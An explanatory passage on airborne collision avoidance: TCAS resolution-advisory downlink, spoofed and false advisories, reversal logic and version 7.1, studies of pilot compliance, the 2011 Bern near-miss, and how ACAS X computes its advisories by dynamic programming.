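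In April 2003 ICAO listed RA downlink as a subject for study, along with whether older radars could at least show that a crew had received an RA. BFU, whose investigation had found that radio reports could come late or get lost, recommended in its May 2004 report that ICAO start developing downlink through Mode S and ADS-B.

SKYbrary's *ACAS*, a guide for controllers, says to expect a report only after an aircraft has started to climb or descend, because flying the aircraft takes priority over talking to the controller. Over Überlingen, the only report came after 23 seconds.

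#### What downlink would have shown in Zurich

The radar picture in Zurich changed at 21:35:12 and again at 21:35:24, which implies an earlier update at 21:35:00. TCAS issued both RAs at 21:34:56. If the RAs had reached Nielsen's display without further delay, the 21:35:00 update would have shown him a climb RA for the Tupolev and a descend RA for the Boeing. At 21:35:03, he repeated his order to the Tupolev to descend.

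The repeated instruction ended the discussion in the Tupolev's cockpit. If Nielsen had kept quiet or told the crew that TCAS had priority, the copilot's objection might have prevailed, but nobody can know, since the instructor had already decided to descend.

If the RAs had missed that sweep, they would have appeared at 21:35:12, a second before Nielsen gave the wrong position and altitude for the Boeing, seven seconds before the Boeing's crew reported their descent and 20 seconds before the collision. A correct instruction might still have helped, but only if he had almost immediately understood the display, spoken and got the Tupolev's crew to reverse. The BFU doubted that the 13 seconds left after the Boeing's report were enough.

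All this assumes that the downlink would have been working. Zurich's radar displays were in fallback mode, which had already removed the visual conflict alert and might have removed an RA display too. Nielsen also turned to the other workstation soon after his last message to the Tupolev, so a text label alone might not have drawn his attention back.

#### The trials and the objections

The radio link is not the main difficulty. Lincoln Laboratory used RAs sent down by Mode S transponders for its monitoring around Boston. EUROCONTROL's Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study (FARADS) examined controllers' use of such data, partly through real-time simulations. Some control centres have since introduced RA displays, but ICAO has not made them compulsory.

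Downlink leaves the controller's responsibility unclear. Under the European rule, the ban on new instructions begins only when a pilot reports an RA. If the controller's screen shows an RA that nobody has reported, the rule does not require him to treat it as a report. He may neglect an aircraft for which he is still responsible if he stays silent, or contradict TCAS if he speaks. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations says downlink should be used only if legal responsibilities are clear, delivery is prompt and false alerts are very few.

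An RA on the controller's display also does not show whether the crew is following it. The Tupolev's label would have read "climb" while the aircraft descended. A controller who relied on the label would have thought the aircraft was climbing, and one who compared the label with the altitude would have needed another radar update to be sure it was descending.

Many RAs occur when aircraft are in no real danger, so frequent labels could also distract controllers or tempt them to intervene. This seems a weaker objection than the one about responsibility. A controller who sees an unnecessary RA at least knows why an aircraft is leaving its level, which the crew may be about to do whether or not the controller sees the RA. Downlink would make the existing rule easier to obey if the law treated an RA on the screen like one reported by radio.

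### False and forged advisories

The rule assumes that an RA is a response to a real aircraft. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received TCAS alerts about aircraft that were not there, and some broke off their approaches. At a Senate hearing later that month, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the US Navy had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone equipment on frequencies close to those of TCAS, and that the FAA had warned against using those frequencies.

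In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory about two weaknesses in TCAS II that an attacker could exploit. An attacker with suitable radio equipment could send false signals that make TCAS track a nonexistent aircraft and possibly issue an RA. An attacker could also imitate a ground station and lower the system's sensitivity until it issued no RAs at all. CISA considered both attacks feasible in a laboratory but unlikely outside one, since they need very specific conditions. Moving to ACAS X or a newer transponder standard removes the second weakness, but CISA knew of no remedy for the first.

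A pilot might therefore want the right to reject an RA that looks false, especially if the controller sees no traffic, but this could be dangerous because the controller's radar picture could be out of date or the controller could be looking in the wrong place. A crew has about five seconds to respond, and a false RA sounds the same as a real one.

Ignoring a real RA can have worse consequences than following a false one. A crew that follows a false RA may have to abandon a landing or leave their level by several hundred feet. If they flew the standard response for 35 seconds toward an aircraft that had been 1000 ft above or below them, and neither TCAS reacted further, only 290 ft would separate the two aircraft. This is dangerous, though TCAS would normally detect the second aircraft and change its advice. If a crew ignores a real RA, they may have no protection left.

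This comparison favours following the RA when a crew has no specific reason to doubt it. The case for doing so is weaker when many aircraft receive false RAs in the same place, as near Washington. Authorities, unlike a crew in an encounter, have time to compare reports, and they can stop approaches, find the transmitter or tell crews beforehand how to operate TCAS in the area.

A deliberate attack is harder to defend against, because TCAS cannot check who sent a Mode S message. If crews always obey, anyone who can forge a convincing RA can move an airliner off its clearance. Letting each crew decide whether an RA is genuine would sacrifice some of the protection against real collisions, and crews would still have no way to recognise a forgery. The remedy has to be better checks on the signals, such as comparing a reported position with an independently measured one.

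## What happens when a crew does not follow an advisory?

If one crew flies against its resolution advisory (RA), the other crew's RA can lead to a collision. TCAS can respond with a reversal, which switches both RAs to the opposite sense. A reversal over Überlingen would have told the Tupolev's crew to descend, which they were already doing, and the Boeing's crew to climb. TCAS did not issue one, because the software of the time did not detect that the Tupolev was flying the wrong way.

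### Why TCAS did not reverse at Überlingen

Version 7 of the software reversed an RA only if four conditions held at the same moment. Kuchar and Drumm list them:

- The aircraft had priority, meaning the lower Mode S address. The other aircraft could reverse only when the priority aircraft directed it to over the data link.
- The existing RA, if the crew followed it, would not give enough separation.
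- A reversed RA would give enough separation.
- The two aircraft were already at least 100 ft apart in altitude. This kept TCAS from reversing just as the aircraft crossed.

The Tupolev had the lower address, so only its unit could start a reversal.

| Condition | Tupolev, which had priority | Boeing, if it had had priority |
|---|---|---|
| Existing RA inadequate | Not until the last few seconds | Met |
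| Reversed RA adequate | Not decisive | Met |
| At least 100 ft apart | Not met | Not met |

The second condition in the list failed because the Tupolev's unit tested its climb RA on the assumption that the crew would climb. At 21:35:10, 22 seconds before the collision, the Tupolev was descending at about 2000 ft per minute and the Boeing at about 1500. By a rough calculation, if the Tupolev's crew had begun to climb 2.5 seconds later, the delay TCAS assumes once an RA is in progress, the Tupolev would have been about 250 ft higher at the end of those 22 seconds than at the start, and the Boeing about 550 ft lower. The predicted gap was therefore about 800 ft, more than the 600 ft TCAS seeks at that altitude, so the climb RA still looked adequate although the crew was not following it.

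The Boeing's unit had more accurate information, because its own crew was following the RA and it could measure the Tupolev's descent. It would have predicted a collision and found that a climb would avoid it. But the aircraft stayed within 100 ft of each other's altitude throughout the descent, so the last condition would have blocked the reversal. Kuchar and Drumm conclude that the aircraft would probably have collided whichever had priority.

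Simply making reversals easier would also have been dangerous. In many encounters a reversal reduces separation, and TCAS has to decide whether to reverse using data that lag behind sudden manoeuvres. A crew that responds late to a reversal may also move the wrong way at the worst moment.

### How often the same fault occurred

After the accident, researchers searched European records and found ten encounters, including Überlingen, in which one aircraft flew opposite to its RA, TCAS did not reverse its advisories, and the aircraft collided or nearly did. EUROCONTROL estimated from the flight hours examined that such situations arose more than 50 times a year in Europe and might cause a collision every four years. That seems high compared with Lincoln Laboratory's estimate of one collision every three years without TCAS, but the two figures come from different methods, and ten events is a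 small sample for estimating a collision rate.

Lincoln Laboratory found two such events around Boston. In April 2005 an aircraft with TCAS received a descend RA against one without it, and the pilot complied. The other pilot also descended, presumably to avoid the first aircraft after seeing it. TCAS then ordered a faster descent, and the other aircraft also descended faster. TCAS reversed the RA to a climb only as the aircraft passed each other, 0.3 NM apart horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Neither pilot had disobeyed an RA, since the second aircraft could not receive one.

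### What version 7.1 changed

Researchers funded by EUROCONTROL proposed two changes to the reversal logic. The first was for TCAS to compare the aircraft's recent vertical motion with its RA. If the two did not match, TCAS would predict the aircraft's path from its actual vertical speed instead of an assumed response. The second was to remove the 100 ft condition in a vertical chase, where both aircraft climb or descend together. With both changes, TCAS would have reversed the RAs over Überlingen whichever aircraft had priority.

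The FAA and EUROCONTROL tested the proposal between 2004 and 2006. For this study, Lincoln Laboratory simulated encounters between two TCAS-equipped aircraft in which one crew did not follow its RA. Among the encounters where the new logic altered the result, it increased the vertical separation in 92%, prevented a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 22%, and caused one in 2%. These percentages cover only the encounters that the change affected, so they do not give the reduction in overall collision risk.

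Version 7.1 also replaced a confusing announcement. When a crew only needed to climb or descend more slowly, the older software announced "adjust vertical speed, adjust". The correct response was always to reduce vertical speed, but the announcement did not include the direction of the change, and pilots had to read the new limit from the display. OPSGROUP, a network of pilots and flight operations staff, says that in many cases crews increased their vertical speed. A crew climbing towards an aircraft above them would then have approached it faster. Version 7.1 announces "level off" and always requires a vertical speed of zero. This is sometimes a larger change than necessary, but the crew has only one manoeuvre to remember.

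The European Union required version 7.1 in new aircraft from 1 March 2012 and in existing aircraft from 1 December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision. ICAO's dates were 1 January 2014 for new installations and 1 January 2017 for all aircraft required to carry the system.

### How crews respond in practice

The new logic limits the harm when a crew goes the wrong way, but most of the protection still depends on crews following their RAs. In Lincoln Laboratory's recordings around Boston, pilots responded to climb RAs as promptly and strongly as TCAS assumes in only 13% of cases. In 63% they moved in the right direction but too slowly or too late, and in 24% they moved in the opposite direction. Kuchar and Drumm believe that some of the pilots who moved in the opposite direction had the other aircraft in sight and decided they did not need the RA.

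A larger study by Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used a year of radar data from the busy western and central part of Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. The aircraft's transponders had sent their RAs to the ground, so the researchers could compare each instruction with what the aircraft then did. They examined 1,176 initial RAs that lasted at least eight seconds. They left out 144 that only told the crew to avoid certain vertical speeds, because the messages did not include the limits.

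The study scored the remaining responses in two ways. Method A followed industry guidance and compared the vertical speed eight seconds after the RA with the required one. Method B checked whether the vertical speed had changed as much as it should have by then, allowing the pilot five seconds to react and a normal acceleration of 0.25 g.

| Response eight seconds after the RA | Method A | Method B |
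|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | counted as too weak | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

International federations of controllers and pilots quoted the 38% and 34% in a joint reminder, IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, and called the trend alarming. The 34% is misleading. Of the 348 responses that Method A classed as opposite, 315 were to "level off" RAs, and Method A can class a correct response to one of these as opposite. For example, if an aircraft is climbing at 2100 ft per minute and the pilot reacts after five seconds, reducing the climb at 0.25 g, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 ft per minute eight seconds after the RA. Method B counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed the wrong way since the RA.

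Many of the responses were late. Under Method A, among RAs that lasted at least 12 seconds, crews had followed 55% by then, and the share of opposite responses fell to 17%. Among those that lasted 16 seconds, it fell to 11%. Michalski and Drozdowski think Method A may overcount opposite responses but say that only data recorded on board could show whether it does. Airlines do not generally share such data, partly for commercial and legal reasons. The airline association IATA planned to add Method B indicators to its flight-data dashboard for participating airlines in 2025.

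#### Climb and descend RAs

Method B gives worse results for the RAs that matter most. Eight seconds after a climb RA, 29% of crews were following it, 41% were responding too weakly and 24% had not measurably responded. The results for descend RAs were similar, with 34% following. The shares following were lower at 12 seconds, at 21% for climb RAs and 31% for descend RAs. Nearly four in five crews whose RA was still in force kept to their first reaction.

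Crews in level flight, like both crews over Überlingen, were the least likely to respond. Of 38 level aircraft that received a climb or descend RA, only two followed it properly. Eleven responded weakly, 24 did not measurably respond and one went the wrong way. The numbers are small and the radar data are coarse, with updates every four seconds and an error tolerance of 300 ft per minute, but an error of that size cannot make a climb at 1500 ft per minute look like level flight.

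Pilots sometimes say they ignored an RA because they could see the other aircraft, an explanation that is more plausible at low altitude. The European data give it little support, since crews also followed climb and descend RAs poorly at high altitude. The study did not investigate why.

In the few close encounters available for comparison, aircraft passed closer together vertically when crews responded poorly. With Method B, the vertical gap at the closest point averaged 393 ft for five crews who followed a descend RA and 250 ft for nine who did not respond. One crew that went the opposite way had a vertical gap of 69 ft.

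Only five of the second RAs lasting at least eight seconds were reversals. Two crews followed theirs, one overreacted, one responded too weakly and one manoeuvred the wrong way. Five cases are far too few to judge how well crews handle reversals, the remedy that version 7.1 improved.

Airline crews followed their RAs most often, at 59% under Method B, compared with 51% for cargo crews, 41% for crews in military and other operations, and 40% for business aviation crews. The study found no clear difference between aircraft registered in European countries and those registered elsewhere.

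#### Aircraft that cannot receive an RA

Some crews never get an RA because TCAS is in the wrong mode. In two weeks of European airline traffic, 696 of 122,068 flights spent at least five minutes above 10,000 ft in a mode that issues only traffic advisories (TAs). Michalski and Drozdowski think most of these crews had selected the mode by mistake. On another 1,715 flights, 1.4% of the total, TCAS was not working or was switched off. Other aircraft can still receive RAs against an aircraft in TA-only mode, but the two TCAS units do not coordinate.

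On 21 January 2011, controllers allowed an American Airlines Boeing 777 to converge with two US Air Force C-17 transports off New York. The C-17s were in TA-only mode, as Air Force rules for formation flying required. The 777's crew received two RAs to descend and then a third, a reversal, to climb. According to FlightGlobal, the 777 and the leading C-17 passed about 2300 ft apart at the same altitude.

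### Needless alerts and trust

Kuchar and Drumm warn that false alarms may lead pilots to distrust TCAS and ignore it. There is good evidence that needless alerts are common. "Level off" RAs made up 65% of the initial RAs in the European study. They typically come during routine level-offs 1000 ft above or below another aircraft. Olszta and Olson, of Lincoln Laboratory, analysed 36,689 RAs from five busy areas around American airports because some aviation organisations wanted fewer such alerts.

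A crew that responds late to a "level off" RA usually sees no harm from it. In the European study, the average vertical gap at the closest point was more than 500 ft even when the crew had not responded. Many experts believe that pilots often level off only when they reach their cleared level, as planned. Over time, responding late without harm could teach pilots that RAs are not urgent, although nobody has measured how much this affects their response to a climb or descend RA.

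Lack of practice is another plausible explanation. The European data contain 1,256 initial RAs, or about one in 7,000 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one roughly every nine years. Only 270 of those analysed were climb or descend RAs, so a pilot might expect about one in a career. RAs were far more frequent around Boston, yet crews there also responded poorly to climb RAs. Needless alerts are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

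Airlines can reduce needless RAs without changing TCAS. Pilots can follow ICAO's advice to slow their climb or descent before levelling off, but they have to remember to do it. Airbus has developed a function called TCAS Alert Prevention (TCAP) that does this automatically. If TCAS issues a TA when the aircraft is close to its target level, the autopilot starts to level off earlier and at a lower vertical speed, so TCAS is less likely to predict a collision.

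### The near-collision near Bern

On 10 June 2011, a crew who had learned about Überlingen in training made a similar choice to the Tupolev crew's. A Germanwings Airbus A319 was descending towards Stuttgart while a Raytheon business jet climbed towards it from the opposite direction. Squawk7777 (2013) posted the Aviation Herald's summary of the Swiss investigation on a pilots' forum, in *Final report of near-miss (Bern) June 2011*.

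A controller had cleared the Airbus to 25,000 ft by radio but entered 28,000 ft in the computer. None of the five controllers involved noticed the difference. Meanwhile, controllers had cleared the Raytheon to climb to 27,000 ft. When the Airbus passed 28,000 ft, its new controller realised something was wrong and asked the crew to confirm they were maintaining 27,000 ft. The crew took the question as an instruction and began to level off.

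TCAS then issued RAs for the Airbus to keep descending and the Raytheon to climb, although their paths would cross. The Airbus crew complied. The Raytheon was already climbing and needed to climb only slightly faster. Fourteen seconds after the Raytheon's RA began, another controller, who did not know about the RAs, told its crew to "descend immediately" to 26,000 ft. The crew read the instruction back and descended, so both aircraft were descending.

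About ten seconds later the controller told the Raytheon's crew to turn right. He then realised that both crews probably had RAs and told the Raytheon's crew to follow TCAS. By that time the Airbus was at 25,725 ft and the Raytheon at 25,625 ft. TCAS reversed both RAs, telling the Airbus to climb and the Raytheon not to climb. The Airbus crew responded at once and the aircraft separated. According to radar data, the smallest separation was 50 ft vertically and 0.6 NM horizontally, while the Airbus's TCAS recorded 130 ft vertically.

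The recorded altitudes were 100 ft apart when the reversal came, so even the old logic could have allowed it. The altitude gap over Überlingen never reached 100 ft.

The investigators found that the Airbus crew had acted correctly, although its first officer had only 278 flying hours. Both Raytheon pilots had qualified as captains, with 8,120 and 11,279 hours, and had received TCAS training that covered the Überlingen accident. The investigators did not accept surprise as an explanation, because the drill is kept simple so that surprised pilots can still perform it. They concluded that the Raytheon's crew was "essentially not sufficiently familiar with dealing with TCAS".

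The Tupolev's crew heard the controller first, but the Raytheon's crew had already been following the RA to climb for 14 seconds when a controller spoke urgently and they abandoned it. ICAO's rule that crews must follow the RA was by then more than seven years old. The Swiss case suggests that crews need repeated practice in which a controller contradicts TCAS, as well as a clear rule and classroom knowledge.

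### Autopilots that fly the RA

If the autopilot is on when an RA comes, Airbus's AP/FD TCAS function flies the aircraft to the required vertical speed. If the pilot is flying by hand, the flight director, a guidance symbol on the main display, shows how to reach that speed. The pilot can disconnect the autopilot at any time. Airbus first certified the function on the A380 in 2009 and later brought it to its other airliner families.

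Airbus presents its automatic response to resolution advisories (RAs) as an answer to EUROCONTROL's finding that crews did not correctly follow more than 40% of them. An autopilot avoids the most common faults in the data, which are hesitating and pulling too gently. In Lincoln Laboratory's simulations of the unmanned Global Hawk, whose pilot responds to RAs from the ground, the risk of collision rose sharply once the delay exceeded 10 to 15 seconds. With long enough delays, a collision was more likely with TCAS than without it. Kuchar and Drumm thought that an automatic response might significantly improve safety for such aircraft.

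Direct evidence from airline service is weaker. Michalski and Drozdowski found that 61% of crews in the Airbus A320 family followed their RAs, compared with 54% in the Boeing 737-800 and 737-900, but found no clear difference between the two manufacturers. They did not separate aircraft with the automatic function from those without it, so their data cannot show whether the function helps.

The main argument for leaving the manoeuvre to the pilot is that TCAS cannot detect some problems, such as a storm or a faulty altitude report. If the response were automatic, the aircraft would follow a false or forged RA without anyone first considering whether it made sense. Kuchar and Drumm raise a similar concern about unmanned aircraft, whose remote pilots may struggle to notice a wrong altitude report or an intruder manoeuvring against its RA. Pilots who rarely fly an RA by hand may also do it badly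 when the autopilot is unavailable.

These objections are weakened by the fact that pilots do not normally have time to check an RA before acting on it, and the rules already require them to follow it. The automatic function flies the correct manoeuvre even if the pilot is confused or slow to react, and a pilot who knows that the manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft can still intervene.

Automatic execution of RAs would not necessarily have prevented either of the two events in which a crew obeyed a controller. The Raytheon's pilot disconnected the autopilot at the TA, and the Tupolev's captain was already pushing the control column forward when the RA came. The function would have helped only if the crews had left the autopilot on and let it fly against the controller's instruction.

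## How does ACAS X calculate its advisories?

Once a second, ACAS X estimates a score for every advisory it could issue, and for issuing none, and selects the option with the lowest score. The score covers both the risk of a collision and the disruption an alert causes. The designers compute most of these scores long before any flight, and the aircraft carries them in a table.

The designers describe how aircraft and pilots behave, assign a penalty to each event they want to avoid, and let a computer find the advice with the lowest average penalty. This replaces hand-written rules for when to alert and which way to send a crew. Lincoln Laboratory developed the method for the FAA, partly because TCAS had become so hard to change. Version 7.1 of TCAS took nearly six years to develop and validate despite containing only a few changes, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance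 System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013). The laboratory published the models and penalties of its prototypes between 2010 and 2013. Formal work on the standard was due to begin only in October 2013, so the certified tables may use different values.

### The model of an encounter

The designers treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. At each step the system chooses an action, and chance determines the encounter's next state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. The state must therefore include everything about the encounter that affects what happens next. Some states and actions carry a penalty.

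Asmar and Kochenderfer (2013), in *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, described the state with five quantities:

| Quantity | Range | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | −4000 to 4000 ft | 31 |
| Own vertical speed | −10,000 to 10,000 ft per minute | 25 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −10,000 to 10,000 ft per minute | 25 |
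| Time until the aircraft could be in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) | 0 to 40 s | 41 |
| Current advisory and the crew's response to it | – | 19 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives about 15 million states. The optimization looks 40 seconds ahead in one-second steps, slightly further than the longest TCAS threshold for an RA (35 seconds). Each additional quantity would multiply the size of the table, so the designers handled the horizontal positions of the aircraft separately.

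The actions are to issue no advisory, "do not climb", "do not descend", or an instruction to maintain the present climb or descent, or to climb or descend at 1500 or 2500 ft per minute. Some actions are available only in certain states. For example, an RA to descend at 2500 ft per minute can only follow an earlier RA to descend.

### Random movements and slow pilots

TCAS extends each aircraft's path in a straight line. The ACAS X model instead gives an aircraft a small random vertical acceleration every second unless its crew is carrying out an RA. The first model in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) draws these accelerations from a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 3 ft per second squared. One second at that acceleration changes the vertical speed by 180 ft per minute. Most simulated aircraft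 therefore fly fairly straight, but a few drift into a climb or descent that a straight-line projection would miss.

The computer cannot follow every possible acceleration, so it uses five representative combinations. In one, with a weight of one third, neither aircraft accelerates. In the other four, with a weight of one sixth each, one of the two aircraft accelerates up or down. The resulting position usually falls between the values in the table, so the program divides the probability among the surrounding values and gives more to the nearer ones.

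Like TCAS, the simplest prototype assumed that pilots respond exactly five seconds after an RA. Its table contained no first RAs in the last five seconds, because an RA then would have added a penalty without changing the outcome. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos then replaced the fixed delay with a probability. Each second, a pilot who has not responded to a first RA has a one in six chance of doing so. The average delay is still five seconds, but about 16% of pilots have not responded after ten chances. For a later RA, such as a reversal, the chance is one in four each second and the average delay is three seconds.

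Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tried two assumptions about a pilot who has not yet reacted to a reversal. In one version he stops following any RA, and in the other he keeps following the old one. The second version's table reversed the RA in more situations, to leave time for the slow change of direction. Neither version included a crew that flies against its first RA, as the Tupolev's crew did. They suggested using radar recordings of real responses to build a more representative model.

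### The price of an alert

An NMAC costs 1, and the designers set all other costs in proportion to it. Asmar and Kochenderfer used these values, among others:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 |
| First alert | 0.0025 |
| Strengthening an RA | 0.009 |
| Reversing an RA | 0.008 |
| Weakening an RA | 0.001 |
| RA that requires a change of vertical speed when the aircraft are more than 500 ft apart in altitude | 0.01 |
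| The same when they are more than 1000 ft apart | 0.03 |

With an alert cost of 0.0025, 400 alerts cost as much as one NMAC. If no other costs applied, an alert would be worthwhile whenever it reduced the probability of an NMAC by more than 0.25 percentage points. The 2011 prototype used an alert cost of 0.01, so 100 alerts cost as much as one NMAC. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos admitted that they chose those first values "somewhat arbitrarily". Some of the later costs are high enough to prohibit an action. For example, a "maintain" instruction at less than 1500 ft per minute costs 1, as much as an NMAC.

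The model also includes small rewards, which it treats as negative costs. A reward for every second without an advisory favors ending an RA once the danger has passed. "Do not climb" and "do not descend" each have a reward of 0.0001, 100,000 times the reward for a second without an advisory, to favor them over stronger instructions.

### Working backwards from the closest approach

The computer starts at the end of the countdown, because the cost there is easy to determine. With no time left, a state costs 1 if the aircraft are within 100 ft of each other in altitude, and 0 otherwise. One second earlier, the cost of an action is its own price plus the average cost of the states that may follow, weighted by their probabilities. The same calculation then gives the costs with two seconds left, with three, and so on:

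J(k, s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × J(k − 1, s′)

Here k is the number of seconds left, s is the present state and a is an action. C(s, a) is the immediate cost of that action, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that it leads to state s′. The sum covers all possible next states. J(k − 1, s′) is the cost of continuing from s′ in the best possible way, which the previous round has already calculated:

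J(k, s) = the smallest J(k, s, a) over all available actions a

This is the Bellman recursion, and solving it step by step is called dynamic programming. The main advantage of dynamic programming is that the computer never has to list complete flight paths. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, the collision avoidance model has more possible paths than the universe has particles, yet a desktop computer can complete the calculation in about ten minutes. The table takes up about 300 megabytes.

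The table contains the cost of every available action in every state, not only the best action. In flight, the real situation usually lies between stored states, so the system averages each action's costs from the nearby states, which it could not sensibly do with the actions "climb" and "descend" themselves.

### A case small enough to work by hand

Suppose the relative altitude h is a whole number, positive when the crew's own aircraft is above the intruder. Without an advisory, h changes by −1, 0 or +1 each step with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The only advisory is to climb, which has a penalty of 0.12 per step. With it, the crew climbs and h rises by 1 with probability 0.8, and otherwise h stays the same. If h is 0 at the end, there is an NMAC, which has a penalty of 1.

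With one step left, the costs are:

| h | No advisory | Climb advisory | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 or +2 | 0 | 0.12 | No advisory |
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.92 | No advisory |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 | Climb |
| +1 | 0.25 | 0.12 | Climb |

At h = 0, the aircraft have an even chance of staying level with each other if there is no advisory, so the expected cost of not issuing one is 0.50. The expected cost of issuing one is 0.12 for the advisory itself plus 0.2 for the probability that the crew does not climb, a total of 0.32. At h = −1, an advisory would probably bring the aircraft level with the intruder, so its expected cost is 0.12 + 0.8 = 0.92.

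The better choices from this table feed into the calculation for two steps left. At h = 0, the costs are:

- No advisory: 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.2525
- Climb advisory: 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.28

The best policy is therefore to wait one step, even though the aircraft are level with each other. If they are still level with one step left, the system issues the advisory then.

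Waiting has the lower expected cost, even though it leaves a 16% probability of an NMAC, compared with 4% for alerting at once. Its cost is lower because it avoids some alerts, which have a high cost of 0.12 each in this example. If the alert cost were 0.05, waiting would have an expected cost of 0.20 and alerting 0.14, so the system would alert immediately. The system switches from alerting to waiting when the alert cost rises above about 0.098.

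The prototype tables also contain delays of this kind. When both aircraft are level at nearly the same altitude, the best action is often to wait a few seconds and see which of them ends up higher. This avoids some needless alerts and avoids committing a crew to a direction that the system would later have to reverse. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because the TCAS rules contain no such delay.

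If an aircraft is climbing at 1500 ft per minute towards an intruder slightly above it, the best action may be to continue climbing, even though this goes against a pilot's instinct. The aircraft may not have time to stop its climb and pass below the intruder, but it can still pass above.

### Looking up the costs in flight

In flight, the equipment mostly looks up costs in the table. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos describe a simulated head-on encounter with an intruder climbing at about 1100 ft per minute. Fifteen seconds into the encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for a descend advisory, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb advisory, so the system issued the descend advisory. The intruder then began to level off, and the system strengthened the advisory eight seconds after issuing it. The aircraft passed 396 ft apart vertically. A computer of the time needed less than a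 millisecond for each decision.

#### How long until the aircraft are close?

The table assumes an exact countdown, but the countdown is uncertain because either aircraft may turn. The designers therefore calculated a second table from a model in which both aircraft make small random horizontal movements. For each combination of distance, relative speed and direction, this table gives the probabilities that the aircraft will first come within 500 ft horizontally in one second, in two seconds and so on, or not at all within the 40 seconds.

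For each advisory, the equipment multiplies the cost at each countdown value by the probability of that value, and adds the results. In one encounter, the horizontal table gave a 40% probability that the aircraft would not come close within 40 seconds. If they did, the average time until they came close was 12 seconds. Ordinary tau gave a single value of about 22 seconds.

This treatment replaces TCAS's sideways-distance filter. If the aircraft are likely to pass well to the side of each other, most of the probability falls outside the countdown and an alert is rarely the best-scoring action. Separating the vertical and horizontal calculations also reduced storage from more than a terabyte to about 500 megabytes. The separation works because these RAs change only vertical movement. For drones, designers have also computed tables for turns.

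Aircraft on nearly parallel paths may stay within 500 ft of each other for many seconds, and a countdown that ended when they first came that close would ignore the remaining time. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos therefore repeated the last step of the calculation five times, so that an RA could still have value after the aircraft had come close. TCAS handles the same geometry with its fixed distance D.

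#### Imperfect measurements

ACAS X's tracking software passes on a set of possible aircraft positions and speeds, each weighted by its probability, rather than a single best estimate. For each advisory, the system looks up the cost in each of these situations and takes the weighted average.

In the toy case, suppose that one step is left and the sensors give a 55% probability that h is 2 and a 45% probability that it is 0. If the system considered only the more likely value, it would issue no advisory. But the average cost is 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225 without an advisory and 0.12 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.21 with one. The system therefore alerts, because the less likely situation is much more dangerous.

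The method accounts for present uncertainty but assumes, as an approximation, that the system will know the exact situation from the next second on. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos note that this works badly when an action would reveal information, but that the choice of RA makes little difference to how well the sensors can observe the intruder. To save computing time, their 2011 prototype also used only the best estimate of the intruder's altitude and vertical speed. They expected the errors in both to be small.

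The same averaging covers the crew's own response, which the equipment estimates from the aircraft's vertical speed. In one simulation, the estimated probability that the crew was following a newly issued descend advisory was one in six. After the system strengthened the RA and the aircraft began to descend faster, the estimate rose to 0.9 within ten seconds. TCAS 7.1 needs a special rule to detect a crew that is not following its RA, whereas ACAS X uses the estimate in every lookup. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos warn that the estimate may become unstable if pilots act in a way the model cannot explain. That concern applies to a descent like the Tupolev's, since their models contained no pilot who manoeuvred against an RA.

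#### Penalties that depend on the past

The table reflects only the present state, but some considerations depend on earlier events or on conditions outside the five quantities. Adding these to the state would enlarge the table, so Asmar and Kochenderfer's method instead adds penalties during flight to the costs read from the table.

Reversing an RA within ten seconds of issuing it adds an extra penalty of 0.05, which is 20 times the penalty for a first alert. Issuing a new RA within ten seconds of ending the previous one also adds 0.05. An infinite penalty blocks all RAs during the first three seconds of tracking an intruder, while the estimates settle. Another blocks them near the ground, starting below 900 ft and lasting until the aircraft has climbed above 1100 ft, so that RAs do not switch on and off around a single limit.

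These additions make the system easier to adapt, but they weaken the claim that its advice is optimal, because the backward pass does not include them. The costs in the table therefore assume future choices that the penalties may make more costly or rule out.

### Coordination with other aircraft

ACAS X for airliners uses the same coordination messages and the same tie-break by Mode S address as TCAS, so the two systems can work together. ACAS X applies the other aircraft's restriction differently, by giving every incompatible advisory an infinite cost and then selecting the lowest-cost advisory from the rest.

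The backward pass treats the intruder as having no collision avoidance system. Earlier work had examined a joint table of advisories for both aircraft, but the benefit was small and simpler schemes performed better. Asmar and Kochenderfer kept the simple scheme and added two restrictions after studying encounters in which it failed.

One of these restrictions requires the aircraft with priority, which is the one with the lower address, to respect any sense the other aircraft has already chosen. Originally, the priority aircraft could choose any sense, even if the other had already alerted. In one simulated encounter without the restriction, the other aircraft alerted two seconds earlier, the priority aircraft then chose the same sense, and a series of reversals followed. The two passed 15 ft apart vertically. With the restriction, they passed 340 ft apart.

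The other restriction prevents the priority aircraft from reversing its RA for ten seconds after it receives a conflicting message, if the two aircraft are within 200 ft of each other in altitude. This gives the tracking software time to detect that the other crew is manoeuvring. One simulated pair reversed twice and passed 35 ft apart without the restriction, but passed 385 ft apart with it.

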